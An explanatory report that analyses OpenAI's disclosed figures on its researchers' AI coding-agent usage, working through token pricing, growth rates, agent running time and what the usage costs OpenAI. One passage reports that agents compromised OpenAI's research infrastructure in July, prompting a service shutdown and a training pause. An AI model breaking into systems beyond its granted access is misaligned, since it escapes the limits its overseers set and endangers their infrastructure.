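# OpenAI researchers' spending of over $7,000 a day on AI agent tokens

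## What did OpenAI disclose about its researchers' use of AI agents?

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published figures on its researchers' use of AI agents, which write code and run experiments for them. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), by mid-August the median researcher was "using more than $600 per day of inference at API prices", and someone at the 90th percentile of the research organisation was using "more than $7,000 of tokens per day".

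The figure of over $7,000 a day is for a researcher at the 90th percentile of usage. The median researcher used about a twelfth as much. OpenAI calculated both amounts by pricing the tokens its models processed for each person at the rates it charges outside customers, so they don't show what the company actually spent.

OpenAI described the $600 as "at API prices" but did not repeat those words for the $7,000 in the next sentence. They almost certainly apply to both figures, which appear together and would make little sense on different scales. Readers have interpreted them that way. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) treats the figures as a measure of computing volume, not OpenAI's own bill, and The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that they leave out what OpenAI actually pays to run the work.

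Usage has since climbed. OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the new top figure was about $23,000 a day.

### What the dollar figures measure

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a piece of a word. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Outside developers use OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to a model and get text back. They pay a public rate per million tokens, called the API price.

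OpenAI's token prices vary by model. It charges one rate for input (text the model reads), a much lower rate for cached input (text it has recently processed and can reuse), and a higher rate for output. For gpt-5.3-codex, a programming model, the 2026 list prices were $1.75, $0.175 and $14 per million tokens. If the model read two million new tokens, reused ten million cached ones and wrote 200,000 in one session, the session would cost $3.50 plus $1.75 plus $2.80, or $8.05. The same work would cost $21 on chat-latest, a general chat model on the same list. A dollar figure for usage therefore reflects the choice of model as well as the amount of work.

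Most of these tokens come from coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step software or research tasks by writing code, running commands and reading the results. OpenAI released its own coding agent, Codex, in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex usage by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, contrasts older chatbots, which answer users' questions, with agents, which take on a whole task and inspect files, run commands and make changes on their own. By OpenAI's count, Codex accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens inside the company, so a measure of coding-agent use there is close to a measure of all AI use.

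Inference is only part of the computing power that AI research uses. When an agent launches a training run to test an idea, the run uses separate processors, often for a long time. The agent's token count includes the commands that started the run and the logs the agent read afterwards, but not the computing power used by the run itself.

The median and the 90th percentile are positions in a ranking. If ten researchers were ranked by the value of the tokens they use in a day, the amounts might be $0, $0, $200, $300, $550, $650, $1,200, $2,600, $7,000 and $25,000. The median is $600, midway between the fifth and sixth amounts. The ninth researcher, with $7,000, is at the 90th percentile because one in ten uses more. Only the $600 median and the $7,000 figure come from OpenAI, and the other numbers are invented. The uneven distribution is realistic, though, with half the group using little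 or moderate amounts and a few people using a great deal.

The 90th percentile doesn't show how much the top tenth of researchers used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the spring that the company's heaviest user was going through about 100 billion tokens a month and that OpenAI had found someone outside the company who used even more, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Altman didn't give a dollar value for that usage, and OpenAI's heaviest user may not work in research.

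### The "automated research intern"

OpenAI published the usage figures alongside a claim about what its systems can do. In late October 2025, Altman had hosted a livestream on the company's research plans, which Harvey (2025) covered that week in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these aims as the core of the research programme.

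In the September report, OpenAI declared the intern goal met. It defined the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks" while a person directs it, and some of those tasks would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. Tasks of that length are ambitious, but the rest of the definition is easier to meet, since a person still has to choose the problem and state it clearly, and may correct the system along the way. OpenAI did not set a minimum share of tasks that the system must finish or a limit on how much help it may have. Fortune (2026) reported the achievement with the qualifier "according to its own metrics", and OpenAI also qualified its claim with "according to our measurements".

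The spending shows that OpenAI's researchers came to rely on agents. The median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by August they were part of the daily routine. The dollar figures don't show whether the intern exists, because a researcher can spend $7,000 on tokens whether or not the agents solve the problem. OpenAI gave separate evidence on how often agents succeed, and it warned that the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as its usage metrics.

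The next goal is much harder. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune describes as a system able to choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human guidance and checking. It would differ from the intern mainly in who decides what to work on. People still made that decision in August, when OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output.

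### Why OpenAI published the figures

OpenAI's stated reason for the disclosure was recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more. If that loop speeds up, the early signs will appear inside a handful of companies, where outsiders cannot see them. OpenAI wrote that it and its competitors should be "required to publicly track our progress toward RSI", and that it would go on disclosing its own progress even without such a rule. It hoped to inform the public, make disclosure a norm and move the field toward shared ways of measuring progress.

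OpenAI's document assumes a lot of background knowledge for one meant to inform the public. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI never spells out the abbreviation RSI in it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a companion essay, *An Alien Mind*, the same day.

OpenAI argued that automated researchers could also work on safety, but said in the same passage that this does not make rapid recursive self-improvement (RSI) an outcome to pursue. It admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. OpenAI has an interest in appearing both advanced and responsible, and it chose the metrics, gathered the data and wrote the account, so its definitions deserve a close reading. This gives little reason to doubt the usage totals, which a company can take from its own logs.

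The two dollar amounts take up only a couple of sentences of the report. OpenAI also reported other measures of the same shift, including total agent running time (3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday), the number of experiments per researcher and the success rate of agents on tasks of different lengths. In a long passage on security, OpenAI disclosed that on 20 July it temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

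That passage also includes a 59.2% drop in computing for training, which has been reported alongside the dollar figures but has no direct bearing on how many tokens researchers' agents used. The News International opened its story with the $7,000 and, in the same sentence, a 59% cut in computing that it attributed to the July breach. OpenAI instead attributed the drop to further restrictions it imposed on 7 August, because early evidence suggested that Astra, its newest model, might have critical cyber capabilities. The drop was in the processors allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, and work on other models took up about 85% of it.

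### What the figures include and leave out

In an appendix, OpenAI defines "researcher" as any member of its research organisation, including people who build research infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. The $600 median therefore covers all of these people, not only scientists who design experiments. It is hard to guess whether scientists use more or less than that, because a project manager may barely use a coding agent while an infrastructure engineer may keep several running all day.

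The metrics cover "most, but not all" agent usage because the researchers' tools change quickly. Including the missing usage could only raise a person's total, so the published amounts may be too low. OpenAI also calls its measurement efforts preliminary and says that the easiest things to count, such as lines of code, are hard to connect to research progress.

OpenAI did not disclose how many people were in the ranking or their mean usage, so the research organisation's total cannot be calculated. The median and the 90th percentile do set a minimum for the mean. If a tenth of the staff use at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths use at least $600, the mean is at least $940, even if everyone in the lower half uses nothing. The two figures set no maximum. In the group of ten above, the mean is $3,750, but reducing the top person's usage from $25,000 to $10,000 lowers it to $2,250 without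 changing the median or the 90th percentile. The vertical axis of OpenAI's chart could also confuse readers, because its label, as Willison reproduces it, is "Daily $ / researcher", which looks like an average across the staff, although the line shows the median.

OpenAI also does not say whether it counted people who used no agents. In an earlier account of AI use across its departments, OpenAI compared only "active internal users". The September wording, "the median researcher ranked by agent usage", could include or exclude non-users. Excluding them can raise the median considerably even if nobody uses more tokens. In the group of ten, dropping the two people at $0 raises it from $600 to $925.

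"Per day" is equally imprecise, because OpenAI does not state whether weekends count, or whether "mid-August" means one day, one week or a longer average. At $7,000 a day, a heavy user would spend $49,000 a week on tokens if weekends count and $35,000 if they do not. Monthly or yearly estimates that include weekends are therefore 40% higher.

OpenAI also did not disclose which models the researchers used. Willison saw the median climb steeply from late July and guessed that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If the guess is correct, researchers used the model before it had a public price, and OpenAI must have assigned it a price but has not explained how. A newer model with a higher list price would raise the dollar value of usage even if researchers gave their agents no more work.

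## How fast has the spending grown?

In February 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's agent usage was worth almost nothing at API prices. By October it was worth about $2,400 a day, and most of the increase came after mid-July.

OpenAI stated the August figures in the text of its September report and gave the October ones in November. The earlier values are rougher. Willison read those for February, April and June off OpenAI's chart. The July figure comes from EETOP's *OpenAI 内部 AI 编程开销惊人* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a Business Insider story. That figure isn't in the text of the September report, but it probably comes from the chart too, since Willison read the same stretch of the line as $150 to $165.

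| Date (2026) | Median, per day | 90th percentile, per day | Median's doubling time since previous row | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | near $0 | – | – | Chart reading, Willison |
| April | about $50 | – | – | Chart reading, Willison |
| June | about $150 | – | 38 days | Chart reading, Willison |
| July | $162 | – | almost no growth | Press report, EETOP |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 | 16 days | Stated by OpenAI |
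| October | about $2,400 | about $23,000 | 31 days | Stated by OpenAI |

Udinmwen's article has researchers using "up to" $23,000 a day, which sounds like a maximum but is the 90th percentile.

The median grew slightly faster than the 90th percentile, which was about 12 times the median in August and about 10 times in October. The dollar gap still widened, from about $6,400 a day to $20,600. Rounding could account for much of the fall in the ratio. If "more than $600" meant $650, for example, the August ratio was already below 11.

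### How often did usage double?

Going from $600 to $2,400 takes two doublings. Over the 61 days from mid-August to mid-October, that is one doubling about every 31 days. OpenAI's figure is for October, without a specific day, so the doubling time would be 24 days if the figure is for the start of the month and 39 days if it is for the end.

The spring figures are even less certain because the chart's vertical scale runs to $700, which puts both $14 and $50 near the bottom. If the median rose from $50 at the start of April to $600 in mid-August, it doubled 3.6 times, or once every 38 days. If it was really $14 in late March, it doubled 5.4 times in about 140 days, or once every 26 days.

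Emberson reached a similar result for the research group Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, using "breakpoint fits". On a logarithmic scale, usage that doubles at a constant rate forms a straight line. A breakpoint fit allows the line to bend, finds the dates where bending it best matches the data, and measures the slope of each piece. Emberson's monthly doubling therefore describes recent growth and may be based on only a few months of data.

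Based on the values in the table, spending doubled every 35 days on average from the start of April to mid-October, or every 21 days if measured from late July, when the steep climb began. "Roughly every month" is a fair summary of that range, but growth was far from steady. The median hardly moved for about six weeks in June and July, then nearly quadrupled in about four.

### More tokens or more expensive models?

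OpenAI's counts of output tokens don't depend on price, so they help show how much of the rise in dollar value came from researchers using more tokens.

In June, OpenAI reported that median agent use in its research department was 56 times higher than in November 2025. That means use doubled every 37 days on average, almost the same pace as the dollar figures from April to June. Up to June, then, spending rose mainly because researchers used more tokens.

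Over the same seven months, median output rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. Engineering's multiple was lower partly because the average engineer had already moved most of their AI use to Codex by December 2025.

The token and dollar series do not match exactly. Johnston and colleagues, whose paper accompanied OpenAI's account, counted output from both Codex and ChatGPT, while the dollar figures cover coding agents. Output is also a small part of the cost of running an agent. Woolf (2026) estimates in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that cached input makes up 96% to 99% of token spending when agents write code, because an agent rereads the whole conversation at every step.

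Longer tasks therefore raise the cost faster than they raise the output. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its conversation at each step. After 100 steps it has reread about 5 million tokens. After 200 steps it has reread about 20 million, four times as many, although it has written only twice as much. Agents often shorten their history to limit this, but spending can still grow faster than output when researchers hand over longer tasks, even if prices don't change.

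Prices did change after June, in both directions. Woolf's timeline gives these list prices for OpenAI's larger models:

| Model | Date of price (2026) | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $5 | $0.50 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after a cut | 21 August | $4 | $0.40 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $2 | $0.20 | $10 |
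| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |

The fourfold rise in the median from August to October could reflect very different increases in work. If the median researcher used Astra throughout, token use roughly quadrupled. If they moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, where cached input costs twice as much, token use only doubled. A move from Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable in performance, would mean about 40 times as many tokens, because cached input on the newer model costs a tenth as much. These estimates treat cached input as the whole cost, which is close enough if Woolf's percentages hold for OpenAI's researchers. The September report does not break usage down by model, so the dollar figures are a poor measure of how much more work agents did in the autumn.

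Some of the rise could also come from a change in what OpenAI counts. The September metrics left out some usage, and the November ones may have covered more tools. This could hardly explain the whole rise. If the September metrics captured more than half of all usage, counting the rest would less than double the total. The median researcher's total could have risen by more, though, if that person relied heavily on a tool that OpenAI had not yet counted.

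### What caused the jump in late July?

Between July and mid-August, the median rose about 3.7 times, from $162 to over $600. Higher prices on existing models do not explain the rise, because the only OpenAI price change in Woolf's timeline for those weeks is an 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, on 30 July. That cut would have lowered the dollar value of usage.

Willison's guess that staff had gained early access to Astra fits the dates fairly well. The September report shows that OpenAI's researchers ran training experiments on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August, so some version of the model existed by then. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and published the usage figures three days later, so it also had a public price to apply to them.

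Astra's price could account for only part of the jump. Input and cached input cost twice as much on Astra as on GPT-5.6 Sol, and output costs two-thirds more. A researcher who switched completely and did the same work would have gone from $162 to at most $324 a day. Reaching $600 would also require nearly twice as many tokens. A more capable model might well have increased token use that much, since researchers could trust it with more and longer tasks.

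Two facts don't fit the guess well. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security research environments, yet the median kept climbing. If Astra had been driving the growth, the restriction should have slowed it, unless researchers could still use the model for everyday coding in those environments. The median also stayed flat for weeks after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. But staff may have had that model well before its release, in which case it could have contributed to the rise between April and June.

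The security incident is another possible cause. After the shutdown of 20 July, OpenAI restored its training service with tighter restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows around them. Researchers give this kind of programming to agents, and those whose training runs had stopped may have had more time for it. OpenAI does not connect the incident to agent usage, and a burst of repair work should have faded by the autumn, when the median was four times higher again. At most, the incident could have led some people to start using agents more and to continue afterward.

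Throughout the year, researchers ran more agents in parallel, and between January and August they gave agents much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Those gradual changes can explain the long rise better than a sharp bend in late July, but they may still have contributed to the bend. If many people near the median start using agents heavily in the same few weeks, the median can quadruple while the total rises much less, because the heaviest users probably account for most of the total.

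Early access to Astra seems the most likely main cause, because it would have raised both the price of each token and the number of tokens used at about the right time. This is a guess, which OpenAI could confirm or refute by publishing the same chart in tokens, split by model.

### Can it keep doubling?

If the median kept doubling every month from October 2026, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, to about $9.8 million per researcher per day. The supply of computing power is growing far too slowly to support that. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of AI chips for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year.

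Token use that takes up a small share of a company's capacity can grow quickly, but not for long. Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers' agents used 1% of OpenAI's inference capacity today. If their token use doubled every month while capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, they would need all of it in about eight months, leaving nothing for ChatGPT's users or paying developers.

Cheaper models would only delay that point. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. With three times the spending and models 13 times cheaper to run, OpenAI could do about 39 times as much work in a year, which is still about a hundredth of what monthly doubling would require. If list prices also fall, token use has to grow even faster to keep the dollar figure doubling.

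People's attention also limits how fast spending can grow. In the six months before the September report, OpenAI's researchers had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Someone who supervises agents that closely cannot double the number they run every month. Some of the early growth also came from the median researcher going from barely using agents to using them every day, which can happen only once. After that, usage can grow only if people who already rely on agents find more work to give them.

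## How can one person use $7,000 of tokens in a day?

To use $7,000 of tokens in a day, a researcher has to keep several agents running at once, probably through the night. Most of the tokens are text that the agents read repeatedly. At the mid-August price of GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 would buy about 230 million output tokens, which would take a person nearly six years of full-time work to read, and agents write far less than that.

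### How an agent's bill builds up

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run crashed. The agent's software sends the language model instructions, a list of available tools and the task. The model replies with a command, such as one to open the error log. The software runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model has no memory between requests. This repeats until the agent finishes or gives up.

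Here are four such requests with invented token counts, at Sol's mid-August prices of $5 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output:

| Request | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the instructions and the task | 20,000 | 0 | 500 | $0.115 |
| Read the error log | 8,500 | 20,000 | 500 | $0.068 |
| Read the source code and write a fix | 6,500 | 28,500 | 1,000 | $0.077 |
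| Read the test results | 2,000 | 35,000 | 500 | $0.043 |

The conversation is 37,500 tokens long, but the model has processed 120,500 tokens of input because it processed the first 20,000 four times. The total cost is about 30 cents. It would be 68 cents if OpenAI charged full price for text the model had already processed.

The cache discount lasts only as long as OpenAI keeps the processed text. If the cache expires while an agent waits hours for a training run to finish, its next request is billed at full price for the entire conversation. For a conversation of 200,000 tokens, that is $1 instead of 10 cents.

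Output tokens are the most expensive kind. On Sol, they cost six times as much as fresh input tokens and 60 times as much as cached input tokens. They include reasoning tokens, which a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Users never see most of this reasoning. A model might write 2,000 reasoning tokens, costing 6 cents, to produce a 50-token command. OpenAI lets users choose how much a model reasons and charges the same rate per token at every level, so heavier reasoning costs more only because the model writes more.

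OpenAI publishes the formula for the charge on a single request. Adding up the requests of all of a person's agents gives the value of a day's usage:

**Cost = sum over all agents and requests of (fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price)**

Some requests cost more or less than OpenAI's standard rates. On the price list it published in September, long prompts double the price of input and raise the price of output by half. The list also includes a set of rates at twice the standard ones, apparently for Fast mode, which runs the model faster, and other rates at half the standard ones. OpenAI hasn't explained which set it used to value its researchers' tokens, so "at API prices" could mean quite different amounts for the same work.

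### A $7,000 day

Suppose a researcher has 16 agents running on Sol for 24 hours, at the same mid-August prices, and each agent sends the model a request every 30 seconds. That makes 46,080 requests. Suppose also that the average request contains 200,000 tokens of input, of which 195,000 are cached and 5,000 are new, and that the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply, including its reasoning. The cost of one request is then:

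- cached input: 195,000 tokens at $0.50 per million, or 9.75 cents
- fresh input: 5,000 tokens at $5 per million, or 2.5 cents
- output: 1,000 tokens at $30 per million, or 3 cents

That comes to 15.25 cents a request and $7,027 for the day. If the agents ran for only eight hours, the researcher would need 48 of them to spend as much.

A 200,000-token conversation is long but well within the model's limit, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. The day's total is about 9.3 billion tokens. At that rate, the researcher would use 100 billion tokens in 11 days, which is the amount Altman said in the spring that OpenAI's heaviest user used in a month.

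Cached input makes up 97% of the tokens in this example but only 64% of the cost. Woolf's estimate that it accounts for 96% to 99% of spending looks more plausible as a share of tokens. Cached input would reach 96% of the cost here only if the model read nothing new and wrote at most about 135 tokens per request, including reasoning.

The total is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest:

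| Change to the example | Value of the day | Agents needed for $7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7,027 | 16 |
| Conversations half as long | $4,723 | about 24 |
| Sol's prices after 21 August | $5,437 | about 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra at its September price | $13,594 | about 8 |
| Rates doubled for Fast mode | $14,054 | about 8 |
| Conversations twice as long, at long-prompt rates | $22,579 | about 5 |
| No discount for cached input | $47,462 | 2 or 3 |

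The long-prompt row is based on the assumption that Sol's surcharges were the same in August as in September. Doubling the length of the conversations more than triples the cost, because the agent rereads twice as much text and each token of it costs twice as much. A researcher who lets conversations grow very long could therefore reach $7,000 with only five agents.

Outside customers may pay for more than tokens. The September list includes fees of $10 per 1,000 web searches and fees for renting the isolated computers on which agents run their commands. Renting a 16 GB machine for each of the 16 agents would add about $550 a day. OpenAI described its figures as inference and tokens, so they probably exclude these charges.

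### Peter Steinberger's $1.3 million month

The best public evidence on real usage at this scale comes from Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and joined OpenAI as an engineer in February 2026. In the spring he posted a screenshot of a $1,305,088.81 bill for 30 days of API use. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that his team of three ran about 100 Codex agents, which used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, mainly on GPT-5.5. OpenAI covered the bill, so this figure also values the usage at list prices.

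| | Steinberger's team | The $7,000 example |
|---|---|---|
| Value per day | about $43,500 | $7,027 |
| Value per person per day | about $14,500 | $7,027 |
| Agents | about 100 | 16 |
| Requests per agent per hour | about 106 | 120 |
| Tokens per request | about 79,000 | 201,000 |
| Cost per request | about 17 cents | 15 cents |
| Cost per million tokens | $2.16 | $0.76 |

The example's pace of one request every 30 seconds is therefore realistic if all 100 of Steinberger's agents ran continuously. But his requests were much shorter than the example's. If the researcher's requests were also 79,000 tokens long, with the same amounts of new text and output, the researcher would need about 27 agents to reach $7,000.

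Steinberger's tokens cost nearly three times as much each, partly because his team used Fast mode. He estimated that the bill would have been about $300,000 without it, or 77% lower (The Next Web reported 70%).

That estimate is probably too low. The price tracker *Public LLM API Prices* lists GPT-5.5's standard rate for cached input in May as $0.50 per million tokens. At that rate, 603 billion tokens would cost $301,500 even if all of them were cached, and some must have been new input or output, which cost 10 and 60 times as much. Using cheaper models for some of the work could have lowered the total, but GPT-5.5 was the main model. If Fast mode doubled GPT-5.5's price, as it seems to for later models, turning it off would only have halved the bill, to about $650,000.

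At standard speed, the team's usage was worth between $3,300 and $7,300 per person per day. The top of that range is close to what OpenAI reported for its 90th-percentile researcher in August. The 100 agents worked on a single open-source project, so using $7,000 of tokens a day is possible without a large research programme.

Much of the work started automatically, so the three people didn't have to think of a new task for each of 100 agents all day. The agents reviewed proposed changes to the code, scanned new code for security holes, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. Others watched performance tests and posted to the team's chat server when something got slower. Some listened in on meetings and wrote code for features that came up. Researchers can set up similar routines, such as having an agent watch every training run and investigate failures.

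### How many agents do researchers run at once?

OpenAI's researchers run far fewer agents than Steinberger's team, but the number is rising quickly. In October, more than two-thirds of them averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI reports that the share running 8 to 16 at once rose from 1.4% in May to 24.1% in October. Running several agents at once is much rarer elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues found that just over 10% of Codex users managed three or more at once at some point in a given week.

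The peaks in the September report include subagents, which other agents start. If a researcher asks one agent to look into a failed experiment and it hands parts of the job to seven subagents, that single request produces a peak of eight. Each subagent has its own conversation with the model and adds its tokens to the total.

A peak in the number of agents can also be brief, so running time is a better guide to token usage. Someone who runs eight agents for ten minutes and one for the rest of the day has the same daily peak as someone who runs eight from morning to night, but uses far fewer tokens.

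In mid-August, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each for every human workday. That is 24.8 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, or nearly 46 hours.

These are averages, and the heaviest users run their agents for much longer. The top users inside OpenAI were already exceeding 60 agent-hours a day, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI research shows agents handling 8-hour tasks as Codex adoption soars*, a summary of the company's June study.

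We can also use running time to roughly check the $7,000 example. The median and 90th percentile imply that mean usage in August was at least $940 a day. Dividing that by 24.8 hours gives at least $38 per agent-hour, about twice the $18 in the example. This assumes that the dollar and running-time figures cover the same people and the same kind of day, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. If heavy users' agents cost about the same per hour as everyone else's, a $7,000 day would take at most 184 agent-hours, or fewer than eight agents running for 24 hours. Longer conversations, Fast mode or early access to Astra could each explain the higher hourly cost.

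The same calculation for October gives at least $71 an hour. Running time had grown by about 84% since August, while the value of tokens at the 90th percentile had more than tripled. Much of the autumn's growth therefore seems to have come from a higher cost per hour, not only from more hours. A move from Sol to Astra would have had about that effect.

### Why 3.1 agent-workdays aren't 3.1 extra researchers

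The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per person measures how long agents ran, so it doesn't mean that each person gained the work of three additional researchers. An agent that takes half an hour to fix a bug that would have taken a person four hours adds 0.06 of an agent-workday, while one that works on the same bug for eight hours overnight and fails adds a full agent-workday.

Running time can undercount or overcount useful work. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same tasks, the number of agent-workdays would halve even though the researchers got just as much done. If researchers had three agents try the same problem and kept the best answer, the number would triple for one result. Time that an agent spends waiting for a training run also inflates the total if OpenAI counts it.

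Part of the gap between agents and people exists because an agent can run 24 hours a day, while a person works about eight. One agent running nonstop therefore accounts for three agent-workdays. Tunguz, an investor, compares the 3.1 figure to a factory paying for a second and third shift, and points out that engineers may spend the morning sorting out what went wrong overnight.

That sorting out takes human time, which the ratio doesn't subtract. If a researcher spends three hours a day writing instructions for agents and checking their code, those hours count as ordinary human labour and the agents' hours count in full on the other side, so the ratio is the same as if the agents needed no supervision.

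eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. Even that is a little generous, because the number of hours an agent runs depends on its speed and its mistakes as well as on how much work it was given. To estimate how much human labour the agents save, OpenAI would need to know how long people would have taken over the tasks that agents completed, and then deduct the time people spent supervising them.

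## What does this usage cost OpenAI itself?

A researcher who uses $7,000 of tokens in a day probably costs OpenAI between $2,100 and $4,700 in chips and electricity, with the lower half of that range more likely. The cost could be the full $7,000 if OpenAI had to turn away paying customers to free up the chips, or only a few hundred dollars if the chips would otherwise have sat idle.

### List price, running cost and opportunity cost

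The API price is the right figure for a start-up that wants to know what it would cost to work the way OpenAI's researchers do. But it includes OpenAI's profit on each token, which OpenAI doesn't pay when its own staff use the models.

The running cost is what OpenAI spends to produce the tokens, including buying or renting chips, powering them and maintaining data centres. If researchers' usage grows and OpenAI rents more chips to keep up, its expenses rise by the running cost of the extra tokens, not their API price.

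The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same chips, such as serving customers or running experiments. OpenAI should consider this cost when deciding whether researchers should use more or fewer tokens.

Suppose a group of servers can produce $7,000 of tokens a day at API prices and costs $2,100 a day to run. Giving the servers to a researcher for a day could have very different opportunity costs:

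| Situation | What OpenAI gives up | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers would buy all the tokens, and OpenAI can't get more chips in time | The sales | $7,000 |
| Customers would buy all the tokens, but OpenAI can rent replacement chips for 50% more than usual | The rent on the replacements | $3,150 |
| The chips would be idle | Extra electricity, assumed to be a tenth of the running cost | $210 |

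In the first case, the cost is $7,000 rather than $9,100, because OpenAI pays the $2,100 no matter who uses the servers. The cost is that high only if every displaced customer would have paid the API price. OpenAI could make free ChatGPT users wait instead and lose very little revenue. On the other hand, an experiment that led to a better model could be worth far more than $7,000, though nobody can know that in advance.

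Chips have been scarce for much of the past two years. In 2025, OpenAI had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice because demand for ChatGPT and the API exceeded its expectations, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Demand was also growing quickly when OpenAI measured the $7,000. Its annualised revenue rose 35% between the start of July and mid-August 2026, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm. When security restrictions kept some chips from their planned work that August, researchers found other uses for them.

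Some idle chips can't run agents. The idle chips counted in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) include spares kept in case others fail, machines that are out of service, and new racks that nobody has started using. Lending the spares to researchers would reduce OpenAI's protection against failures, and the other two groups can't do any work yet. The more useful spare capacity is on servers that handle customers' requests at busy times and are less busy at night. If researchers' overnight agents run on those servers, their opportunity cost could be close to the price of electricity.

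In August, then, the opportunity cost of a typical token was probably between the running cost and the API price, and lower overnight. Researchers may have little reason to wait until night, since SmarterX, which produces a podcast on AI in business, says OpenAI doesn't cap its employees' usage.

The researchers' usage could cost OpenAI less within a few years. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, puts OpenAI's committed spending on computing at $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028, when the commitment would exceed projected revenue. OpenAI will owe that money whether or not customers use the chips. If customer demand falls short, researchers could use a lot of computing power at almost no extra cost.

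### How much of the API price is profit?

To estimate what it costs OpenAI to provide $7,000 of tokens, we need its margin, the share of revenue left after certain costs. At a 70% margin, OpenAI spends 30 cents on those costs for every dollar of revenue. The available margins cover broad parts of the business, not just API tokens.

The highest margin estimate comes from Muppidi, who cites a person with knowledge of the company's finances. *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* puts OpenAI's "compute margin" at about 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024 and 35% in January 2024. This margin compares revenue with the cost of running models for paying users only. Fortune (2025) describes it as an internal figure that covers both consumer and corporate products.

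OpenAI's adjusted gross margin is much lower, and The Decoder reports that it fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%. Epoch AI calculated a similar gross margin of around 30% from an estimated $6 billion in revenue and $4 billion in inference costs.

The cost of serving free users explains most of the difference between the 70% compute margin and the 33% gross margin. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI spent about $2.9 billion on inference for 910 million free users, and the gross margin includes that cost. *OpenAI's $38 Billion Loss Raises Bigger Questions About AI Economics* (Clark, 2026) puts 2025 revenue at just over $13 billion, and Sacra puts inference costs at $8.4 billion, which implies a margin of about 35%. Without the $2.9 billion for free users, inference costs fall to $5.5 billion and the margin rises to about 58%, which is between the compute margins at the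 start of the year and in October.

Sacra reports projected inference costs of $14.1 billion for OpenAI in 2026. Zitron says in *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026* that the company was on track for $30 billion in revenue. These figures imply a 53% margin before other costs.

| Basis for the estimate | Margin | Running cost of $7,000 of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Paying users, October 2025 | 70% | $2,100 |
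| Paying users, all of 2025 | about 58% | about $2,960 |
| All users, 2026 projections | about 53% | about $3,290 |
| Adjusted gross margin, 2025 | 33% | $4,690 |

The first two rows are better guides, because OpenAI's spending on free users doesn't affect the cost of running a researcher's agents. At the same 30% to 67% of the API price, the median researcher's $600 of usage would cost OpenAI $180 to $400, and the October figure of $23,000 for the 90th percentile would come to $6,900 to $15,400.

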